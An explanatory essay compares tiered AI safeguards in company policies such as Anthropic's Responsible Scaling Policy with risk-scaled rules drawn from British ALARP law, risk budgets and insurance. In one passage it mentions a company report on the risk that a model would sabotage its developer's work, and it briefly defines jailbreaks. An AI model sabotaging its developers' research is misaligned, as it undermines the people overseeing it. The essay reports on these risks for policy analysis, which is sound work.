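# ALARP, risk budgets and insurance as alternatives to tiered AI safeguards

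## How do tiered safeguards differ from safeguards that scale with risk?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They could help people cause large-scale harm, for instance by guiding a terrorist group through making a biological weapon, and many leading developers have published policies on the protection a model must have before release. Most of these policies use tiers. A company names an ability that would worry it, tests each new model for that ability, and commits to a fixed package of safeguards (tighter security around the model, filters on its answers) for any model that has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, nine of which contain thresholds of this kind.

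In older dangerous industries, the rules often make protection rise with the estimated risk instead of setting it by tier. British law obliges the operator of a chemical plant to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so what the operator must do depends on how much risk there is to remove. A regulator can also set a total tolerated risk and divide it up as a budget, and an insurer can charge more for a more dangerous activity. Whether these approaches would suit frontier AI depends largely on whether anyone can estimate its risks well enough.

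### Hazard, risk and expected harm

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes hazards from risks. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* defines a hazard as anything that can cause an adverse effect. Asbestos dust, for example, is a hazard because breathing it can cause cancer. Risk combines the likelihood that a hazard causes harm with a measure of how severe the harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines AI risk in the same way. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is a hazard. The risk it poses depends on the probability that somebody succeeds with its help and on the severity of what follows, such as the number of deaths.

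Multiplying the two gives the expected harm:

expected harm per year = probability per year × severity

The reference case is a hypothetical model with an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people. Its expected toll is 1/10,000 × 10,000, or one death a year. An available safeguard would halve the chance to 1 in 20,000 and the expected toll to half a death a year. These numbers are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

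The risk before any mitigation is usually called inherent risk, and the risk that remains afterwards is called residual risk (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). In the reference case, the inherent risk is one expected death a year and the residual risk is half that.

"One death a year" is an average over 9,999 years in which nobody dies and one year in which 10,000 people do. A factory that loses one worker every year has the same expected toll, yet few people would regard the two as equally bad. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators also treat them differently, setting separate limits for the danger to a single person and for accidents that kill a group at once. The 1 in 10,000 in the reference case is best read as the probability that the model adds to the existing risk. Terrorists could attempt biological attacks before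 these models existed, and where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count only the increase that the AI causes.

A risk threshold is a limit stated in these terms. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold names something a model can do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold that includes no probability or number of deaths: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

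### The staircase and the curve

Setting aside for now what each kind of rule measures, suppose that both use the same estimate of expected deaths per year, *r*. Under tiered safeguards, the required protection rises in steps. For example, a developer might owe nothing extra while *r* is below 0.1, a package costing £1 million a year from 0.1 up to 10, and something far more expensive from 10 upwards. Under risk-scaled safeguards, the required protection rises continuously with *r*. In the simplest version it rises in a straight line, with the developer owing £1 million of protection a year for each expected death, or £1 million × *r*. These prices are fictional, as is the reference case, for which the two rules happen to require the same protection.

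| Model | Yearly chance of a catastrophe killing 10,000 | Expected deaths a year | Owed under the staircase | Owed under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 in 100,000 | 0.09 | nothing | £90,000 |
| B | 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | £1 million | £110,000 |
| Reference case | 10 in 100,000 | 1 | £1 million | £1 million |
| C | 90 in 100,000 | 9 | £1 million | £9 million |

Model A falls just below a tier threshold and Model B just above it. Their risks differ by 0.02 expected deaths a year, surely too little for any evaluator to detect, but under tiered safeguards B's developer owes £1 million and A's owes nothing. If safeguards scaled with risk, B's developer would owe only £20,000 more than A's. Models B and C are in the same tier, so their developers owe the same safeguards even though C is about eighty times as dangerous. With safeguards that scale with risk, C's developer would owe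 about eighty times as much as B's.

The legal scholar Adam Kolber (2021) gives the two shapes general names in *Line Drawing in the Dark*. A law is "smooth" when a gradual change in the input brings a gradual change in the output, and "bumpy" when a gradual change sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one. His main example is reckless killing. Recklessness varies by degree, but at some point a jury must call the crime murder instead of manslaughter, and the sentence may jump by decades. If lawmakers make a small mistake, a smooth law produces only small errors, but a bumpy law can produce a large error for anyone who falls between the line they drew and the correct one. Suppose the first step of the staircase should have been at 0.12 expected deaths instead of 0.1. B's developer then spends £1 million a year that it should not have been required to spend.

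Kolber says smoothing helps on the condition that the smooth law matches what the best moral theory recommends. A curve with the wrong slope requires the wrong amount of protection at every level of risk. For example, if the proper rate were £5 million per expected death, the straight line above would give every model in the table a fifth of the protection it should have.

Errors in the risk estimate, by contrast, usually matter less under a staircase. Suppose evaluators could place the reference case only somewhere between 0.2 and 5 expected deaths a year. The staircase sets spending at £1 million across that whole range, while the curve sets it anywhere from £200,000 to £5 million. Every error changes spending under a curve, whereas under a staircase most errors have no effect, though a small one near a threshold can have a large effect.

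Tiers also have practical merits. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford workshop, argues that tiers force companies to decide in advance which levels of risk are serious and to commit to a response. A company can also build a fixed package of safeguards before the model that needs it exists.

Tiered safeguards and safeguards that scale with risk would differ less in practice than on paper, because many safeguards can't be adjusted gradually. For example, a company either checks its customers' identities or doesn't. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want continuous measures of how well safeguards work, but accept a series of security levels where no continuous measure exists. Safeguards that scale with risk might therefore increase in many small steps. HSE also doesn't expect operators to respond to every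 small change in a risk estimate. The British duty still scales with risk because HSE presses for stronger controls when sound evidence shows that a risk is "significantly" greater than people had thought, and accepts weaker ones when the evidence shows that it is significantly smaller.

### Three rules that scale with risk

Under ALARP, an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE gives two deliberately extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously justified. Most real decisions also involve a probability, which these examples leave out. The operator estimates the probability and severity of the accident with and without the measure, and the cost of the measure. The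 calculation also uses the value of preventing a fatality, which is the sum of money assigned to each expected death avoided. That value is a matter of public policy, and the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends wider use of evidence-based values for it. The final input is the disproportion factor, which is how many times greater than the benefit the cost can be before the operator may refuse the measure. The courts required gross disproportion without putting a number on it. HSE has rules of thumb but no formula, and allows a larger factor where the risk is higher, so the spending required rises faster than the risk. For the reference case, the developer would compare the yearly cost of the safeguard with the value of half an expected death, weighting the comparison towards safety.

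Under a risk budget, someone decides how much total risk is tolerable and divides that amount among firms, models or causes of harm. In an example from Campos and colleagues, a developer that wants a strong coding model might assign a larger share of its budget to the cyberattacks the model could assist. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuously monitoring the risk of AI systems, contains a formal version in which the budget *B* is the sum of the maximum risks allowed for datasets, hardware and models, and the estimated risk *R* must satisfy *R* ≤ *B*. Applying the limit requires a tolerance and, for each item, a probability and a severity. It doesn't require a value of life or the cost of safeguards, though whoever chooses the tolerance may well have considered both. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should choose the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and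 that developers should publish their own in the meantime. If the tolerance for all frontier models together were five expected deaths a year, the reference case would use up a fifth of it, or a tenth with the safeguard in place. The limit is still a threshold, and a developer comfortably below it has no further obligation, but the budget left for other models varies smoothly with each model's risk.

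Pricing charges developers for the risk that remains but sets no limit on it. An insurer collects a premium in advance, or a court makes the developer pay damages after the event. Ignoring the insurer's overheads and profit, a fair yearly premium equals the probability of the catastrophe that year multiplied by the compensation it would trigger. Halving the probability halves the premium, so a developer has a reason to install any safeguard that costs less than it saves in premiums. The insurer estimates the probability, while courts and legislatures decide how much a defendant must pay for a death. No one has to state how much risk is tolerable. A developer that is able and willing to pay can keep running the risk, which leaves a lot to a company's discretion when the catastrophe is on the scale of the reference case.

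### Capability as a stand-in for risk

All of these rules need an estimate of harm, but the tiers that AI companies use mostly don't, because they are based on capability, which Koessler and colleagues call "an imperfect proxy for risk". The danger from a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Suppose two companies have models with identical scores on every biology test. One company offers its model only to vetted laboratories and monitors how they use it, while the other lets anyone download its model and run it unobserved. The second model is plainly riskier. Similarly, if a government stockpiles a vaccine against the pathogen of greatest concern, the risk falls, but the model stays in its tier because its capabilities haven't changed.

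Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the surrounding threats, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. OpenAI's framework, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it attaches no probability to such an outcome. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it a score of 10 percent on whether a company states its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers.

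Developers still have a decent reason to measure capability, because they can test it. Past incidents offer little data on AI catastrophes, so estimates of the risk have to rely on modelling and expert judgement. Capability tests have weaknesses too. A test shows only a lower bound on what a model can do, and Caputo and colleagues add that it may miss the dangers of a model with very uneven abilities. But two laboratories running the same test have a fair chance of agreeing on the result.

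Developers can use measures of risk and capability together. In Campos and colleagues' scheme, a risk tolerance and a capability level jointly determine the minimum strength of the safeguards. In their fictional example, the developer of a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, would need a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage under 1 percent. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that, for now, companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

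Whether safeguards rise in steps or continuously is therefore a separate choice from whether they depend on capability or risk, even though the usual comparison changes both at once. Caputo and colleagues, for example, define tiers by expected harm. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI combines capability and risk. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define tiers by model capability and may add risk estimates. They describe the safeguards each tier would require and recognise that mitigation should be proportionate to risk. A regulator unhappy with arbitrary lines between tiers could keep measuring capability and add more tiers. Bad risk estimates are a harder problem, because they would undermine tiers defined by expected harm as well as ALARP, risk budgets and insurance premiums.

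## How have fixed tiers worked for frontier AI?

Evaluators have less to establish under a tier than under any rule based on a risk estimate. To apply a weapons threshold like Anthropic's to the reference case, they only have to determine whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical training. If it can, the developer must apply the whole package of safeguards, and nobody has to defend the figure of 1 in 10,000. Engineers also know from the policy what to build in advance. Outsiders can later check whether the company kept its promise, which is much harder when it has promised only to keep risk reasonable.

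Anthropic's early record supports some of this. In October 2024, seven months before it first used them, the company described the safeguards it was planning for its next tier, according to the public log of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The plan had four layers against misuse: access controls that matched the safeguards to the customer, software that screened questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching "jailbreaks", tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. To make theft harder, more than one person would have to approve access to the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

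The log also records some breaches. The first version of the policy required a round of testing every three months, and Anthropic reported after a year that it had finished one round three days late. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The three-day lapse was detectable because the policy set a specific deadline instead of asking for "regular" testing. But Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months, because it said the shorter one led to rushed and poorer tests. The change may well have been right, but it moved the rule towards the company's practice.

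### The safety levels and the precaution of May 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Models at the time were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. Under the policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before a model needed them.

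In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep a model at ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that might have crossed a threshold therefore needed the same safeguards as one that certainly had.

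Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had been able to rule out that earlier models had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it couldn't do so for Opus 4. It therefore applied ASL-3 without having established that the model had reached the threshold.

This is probably the case where tiers have worked best. The safeguards had taken great effort, but they were already built, so the company could act without settling a scientific question that might have taken many months. Under a risk-scaled rule, someone would have had to estimate how much the model raised the chance of an attack before knowing how much protection it needed.

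The package was less fixed than the word "tier" suggests. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with deep knowledge of the company's systems. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Anthropic therefore had to assess risk to decide what the tier should include.

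The same method worked less well for a second kind of danger, AI that speeds up AI research. One threshold in the old policy was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, which partly met what the policy would have required above the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic had applied the full set of safeguards because it was in doubt. This time it took some of the precautions despite formally finding that the model was below the threshold, so the yes-or-no finding no longer fully determined what the company did.

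### What changed in version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 kept capability thresholds but changed what happens when a model crosses one. For each threshold, it lists separately what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could dramatically accelerate research, its own plan includes ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, and systematic tests of how its models behave.

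The industry recommendation at that second threshold is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly Security Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, which means protection against theft by state-level adversaries. It doesn't commit to reaching that standard unilaterally.

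The company also stopped specifying safeguards for tiers further ahead. Earlier versions of its policy were supposed to cover safeguards two levels beyond current models, although Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. It now regards a list of controls for future capabilities as "overly rigid" and prefers to say what a developer must be able to argue. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument. It is also harder for outsiders to check an argument than to check whether a company has installed a promised control, because deciding whether an argument is "strong" takes judgement, and Anthropic makes that judgement first.

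Two new kinds of document fill part of the gap. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, non-binding goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress. In February 2026, for example, it set itself a January 2027 deadline for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover all publicly released models and some internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic must analyse the risk left after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This brings the policy closer to the rules that scale with risk, but it still sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

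Anthropic has replaced its earlier commitment to pause. It had described its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels", but removed that language in version 3.0. Version 3.4, the current text, took effect on July 8, 2026 and requires the company to delay in two situations, both involving models above the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, while Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. The company may still choose to pause at other times.

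Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly safeguards or a pause. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also described the thresholds as "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

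Of these reasons, competition would strain any costly rule that binds only one company, whether tiered or risk-scaled, because a developer that spent heavily to satisfy ALARP would fall behind one that didn't. Ambiguity is a more specific problem for tiers, because the safeguards a model needs depend on which side of a threshold it falls. Anthropic had already conceded in March 2025 that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and used this as a reason to stop promising tests for each new level in advance.

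Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks because it dropped its promise to pause. Breaking that promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and Anthropic won't provoke the same reaction by publishing a Risk Report in which it judges the danger too high and then defends deployment. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was racing ahead without equivalent ones. On balance, they prefer an open admission of limits to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. They also want more binding promises, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the same transparency.

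Other critics put more weight on the promise itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The escape clause doesn't easily answer this criticism because, as Williams and Freund note, Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Even when outsiders can see a company break a tier, the tier disciplines the company only if it expects consequences for breaking or rewriting it. Anthropic lost trust over this change, but version 3.0 remained in place.

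### A threshold met by forecast

The threshold for AI research has been the hardest to pin down. Anthropic has added it, split it, merged it and clarified it, all in less than two years:

| Date | Version | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Two thresholds: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
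| February 2026 | 3.0 | One threshold: a model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Progress means the growth of AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Speed-up from AI doesn't count if it merely offsets a slowdown from other causes |

Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial cause. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training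 by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

Nobody can test a model for that directly. Evaluators have to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI assistance, then decide how much of the difference AI caused. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how Anthropic had done this, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR had extensive access to internal data, so even well-informed evaluators could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

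Five days later Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the safety document for the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated the day before the declaration and said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

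Acting on a forecast makes sense because a threshold meant to warn of runaway progress is of little use if it is triggered only afterwards. But it gives up the main attraction of a capability tier, which was that somebody could test whether a model had reached it. A forecast of how fast research will go is as hard to check as many estimates of risk. It is also hard to tell from the policy what follows from such a forecast. Some duties, including external review of heavily redacted Risk Reports, apply to "highly capable" models that cross the threshold, while the November finding was about future models.

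On November 30 Anthropic postponed the main phase of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident caused the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes its actions as voluntary and unilateral. He wants legislation to slow the whole industry, but still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

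Anthropic held back models nine months after it gave up its promise to do so, which weakens the fear that it would never pause without a binding rule. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from people concerned with AI safety, so outside pressure may have contributed. But the company chose the length of the delay and the condition for ending it, and can change both.

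### The other frameworks and how they score

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have kept more recognisable tiers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, much as Anthropic had done two months earlier.

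The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and recommends a level of security for each. Before releasing a model that reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A model that reaches a tier therefore needs a safety case, which determines what safeguards are enough. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy takes a similar approach. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to adjust their requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

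The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. It graded twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern the process. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have improved a good deal by adopting each other's practices.

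Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. The frameworks often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. This matters even to people who prefer tiers, because a threshold is supposed to mark the point where the danger becomes too great for the existing safeguards. If a company never states how much danger is too great, its tolerance is only implicit in its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is in the right place or whether the safeguards above it are strong enough.

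The researchers also found that the policies left companies discretion where tiers are supposed to constrain them. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development, and many promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them. Such vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to show that it has broken them. Much of the theoretical case for tiers therefore depends on precise policies, which few companies have written.

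The percentages have some limitations. SaferAI took its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray worked on both the framework and the grading. The framework draws on aviation and nuclear power and requires a stated risk tolerance, so a company that declined to state one because it believed nobody could estimate such risks would lose marks. The researchers also graded what companies had written, and warn that practice may differ. These objections apply less to the finding on vague language, because companies could have fixed much of the vagueness by setting precise capability thresholds, without estimating probabilities.

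### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring both tiers and risk estimates. A company can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security Chapter requires "systemic risk acceptance criteria". The company chooses its own capability tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached, but it may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk. It must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, although the estimate may be qualitative rather than numerical. It then decides whether the risk, with a safety margin, is within the limit it has set, and should not go ahead if it isn't.

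California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and they must then follow it. The statute mentions tiered thresholds as an option. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but sets no limit on how probable a catastrophe may be. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

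A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though the SaferAI researchers observe that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Sharp tiers could make such a law easier to enforce, which also gives companies a reason to avoid them. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, so a breach of its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

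New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state doesn't prescribe tiers or a maximum risk.

Companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Amodei writes that the accord advocates steps similar to his proposal for "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They can scrutinize a company's work, but their presence alone doesn't oblige the company to define tiers or estimate its risks.

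## How does the ALARP duty decide how much safety is enough?

American and European laws on frontier AI mostly leave companies to set their own limits on risk. British safety law gives every employer one general duty, to do whatever is reasonably practicable, and each employer must work out what that means for its own business. Judges defined "reasonably practicable" in a series of claims over workplace accidents, the most important of which concerned an accident in a coal mine.

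Joseph Edwards was walking along an underground road at Marine Colliery when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of smooth, slippery material that doesn't bind to the rock around it, in this case a fossilised tree. Nobody could have found it by inspection. Timber supports would have made the side more secure, but only part of the road had them.

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to make such roads secure unless the owner could show that this wasn't reasonably practicable. The owner, the National Coal Board, had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident. It argued that a glassy slant could be hidden anywhere, so it would have to prop up every road in every mine, which would be an impossible burden. The other side's lawyers replied that cost shouldn't count at all.

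In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal accepted that cost matters but still ruled against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and must do so before any accident happens. The owner is excused only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. HSE still uses Asquith's words as its definition of "reasonably practicable".

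The Board lost because it had brought too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The three judges disagreed about what the Board should have counted. One considered only the road where Edwards died, another looked mainly at that road but was willing to consider the Board's obligations as a whole, and Asquith found the evidence inadequate on either basis. An AI developer would face a similar question about what to count. It can't tell in advance which few of its users are planning an attack, so it has to weigh the sacrifice involved in screening all of them.

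Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), a mine owner won. A miner had died when part of the roof of a gypsum mine fell because of a very rare fault. The miners normally tested the roof by tapping it with a hammer, but this fault didn't change the sound. The only protection was to prop up the roof everywhere, which would have cost too much for the mine to stay open. The House of Lords held that propping up the whole roof wasn't reasonably practicable.

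### What the 1974 Act requires

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the duty to employers in general. Section 2 covers a company's own workers and section 3 covers everyone else its work might endanger, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, once prosecutors have shown that a company exposed people to a risk, the company must prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more.

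The burden of proof matters most when the risk is hard to estimate. If neither side can say how likely an accident is, a company that has refused a safety measure can't show that the measure was disproportionate to the risk, and it should lose, as the Coal Board did. A frontier developer under the same law couldn't justify leaving out a safeguard by saying that nobody knew how dangerous its model was.

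The European Commission thought the British wording was too lenient and challenged it in court. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure their workers' safety, and the Commission argued that an employer should escape responsibility only for unforeseeable or exceptional events, never because a precaution cost too much. The European Court of Justice dismissed the challenge in June 2007 (case C-127/05). It held that the directive didn't make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission hadn't shown that the British clause breached it.

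The duty covers any reasonably foreseeable risk, even if nobody has yet been hurt. A company's wealth doesn't affect how much it must do to reduce risk. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025) to hold every operator to the same standard whatever its size or resources.

### Three regions of risk

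HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorted risks into three regions by the yearly chance that they kill a particular exposed person. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, described what operators of major chemical sites had to do in each region.

| Region | Yearly chance of death for one person | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
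| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two limits | Show, for this particular site, that further measures would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Follow up-to-date good practice |

ONR says that the duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions of the table, so the regions are not tiers of legal obligation. An operator running a tiny risk could still be breaking the law if it has skipped a cheap precaution, and the risk might remain unacceptable even after an operator has done everything reasonably practicable. The regions mainly help the regulator decide where to spend its time and how hard to press operators.

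In the reference case, whether the risk counts as broadly acceptable depends on how it is measured. If the 10,000 victims were a random sample of the United Kingdom's roughly 70 million people, each person's chance of dying would be about 1 in 70 million a year. That is one-seventieth of the threshold for a broadly acceptable risk, even though the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing one of the worst disasters in British history.

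For this reason HSE also looks at societal risk, the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, tells them to consider individual and societal risk separately and to require a measure if either justifies it. The withdrawn guidance was much weaker. It said HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and it asked operators only for voluntary measures at low or reasonable cost. Because the danger from frontier AI is spread thinly over very many people, a regulator following that policy would have almost nothing to enforce.

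ONR links its own decisions to the 2001 document, and turns the boundaries between the regions into nine pairs of numbers. The higher number in each pair is the Basic Safety Level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and the lower is the Basic Safety Objective, below which a risk is broadly acceptable. For example, the 2014 edition of ONR's principles sets a Basic Safety Level of 1 millisievert a year for the radiation dose to somebody outside the site, and a Basic Safety Objective of 0.02. ONR generally expects a new plant to meet at least the Basic Safety Levels. It treats the Basic Safety Objectives as targets to reach where reasonably practicable, and inspectors don't usually ask for more once a plant has reached them.

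In a July consultation, ONR (2026) proposed replacing the Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels" and raising several of the numbers. The off-site dose, for example, would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. Under the proposal, inspectors should not seek further improvements from a plant that meets the new levels. ONR stresses that the new levels are not targets for operators, which suggests that some had treated the old objectives as targets. It plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

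After decades of regulating nuclear power, Britain is still debating where the boundaries between the regions belong. The new numbers may not last, because ONR intends to revise its risk framework again when a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules*, a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister had called on the government to define tolerable risk itself. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

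### From good practice to cost and benefit

An operator starts by listing what more it could do. ONR expects it to begin with the safest option and to prefer measures that eliminate a hazard over those that reduce it, and measures that reduce it over those that only control it. ONR also prefers engineered protection to rules that people have to follow. The developer in the reference case might list leaving dangerous biology out of the model's training data, limiting the model to vetted customers, filtering its answers, and monitoring how people use it. Partial measures and combinations belong on the list too.

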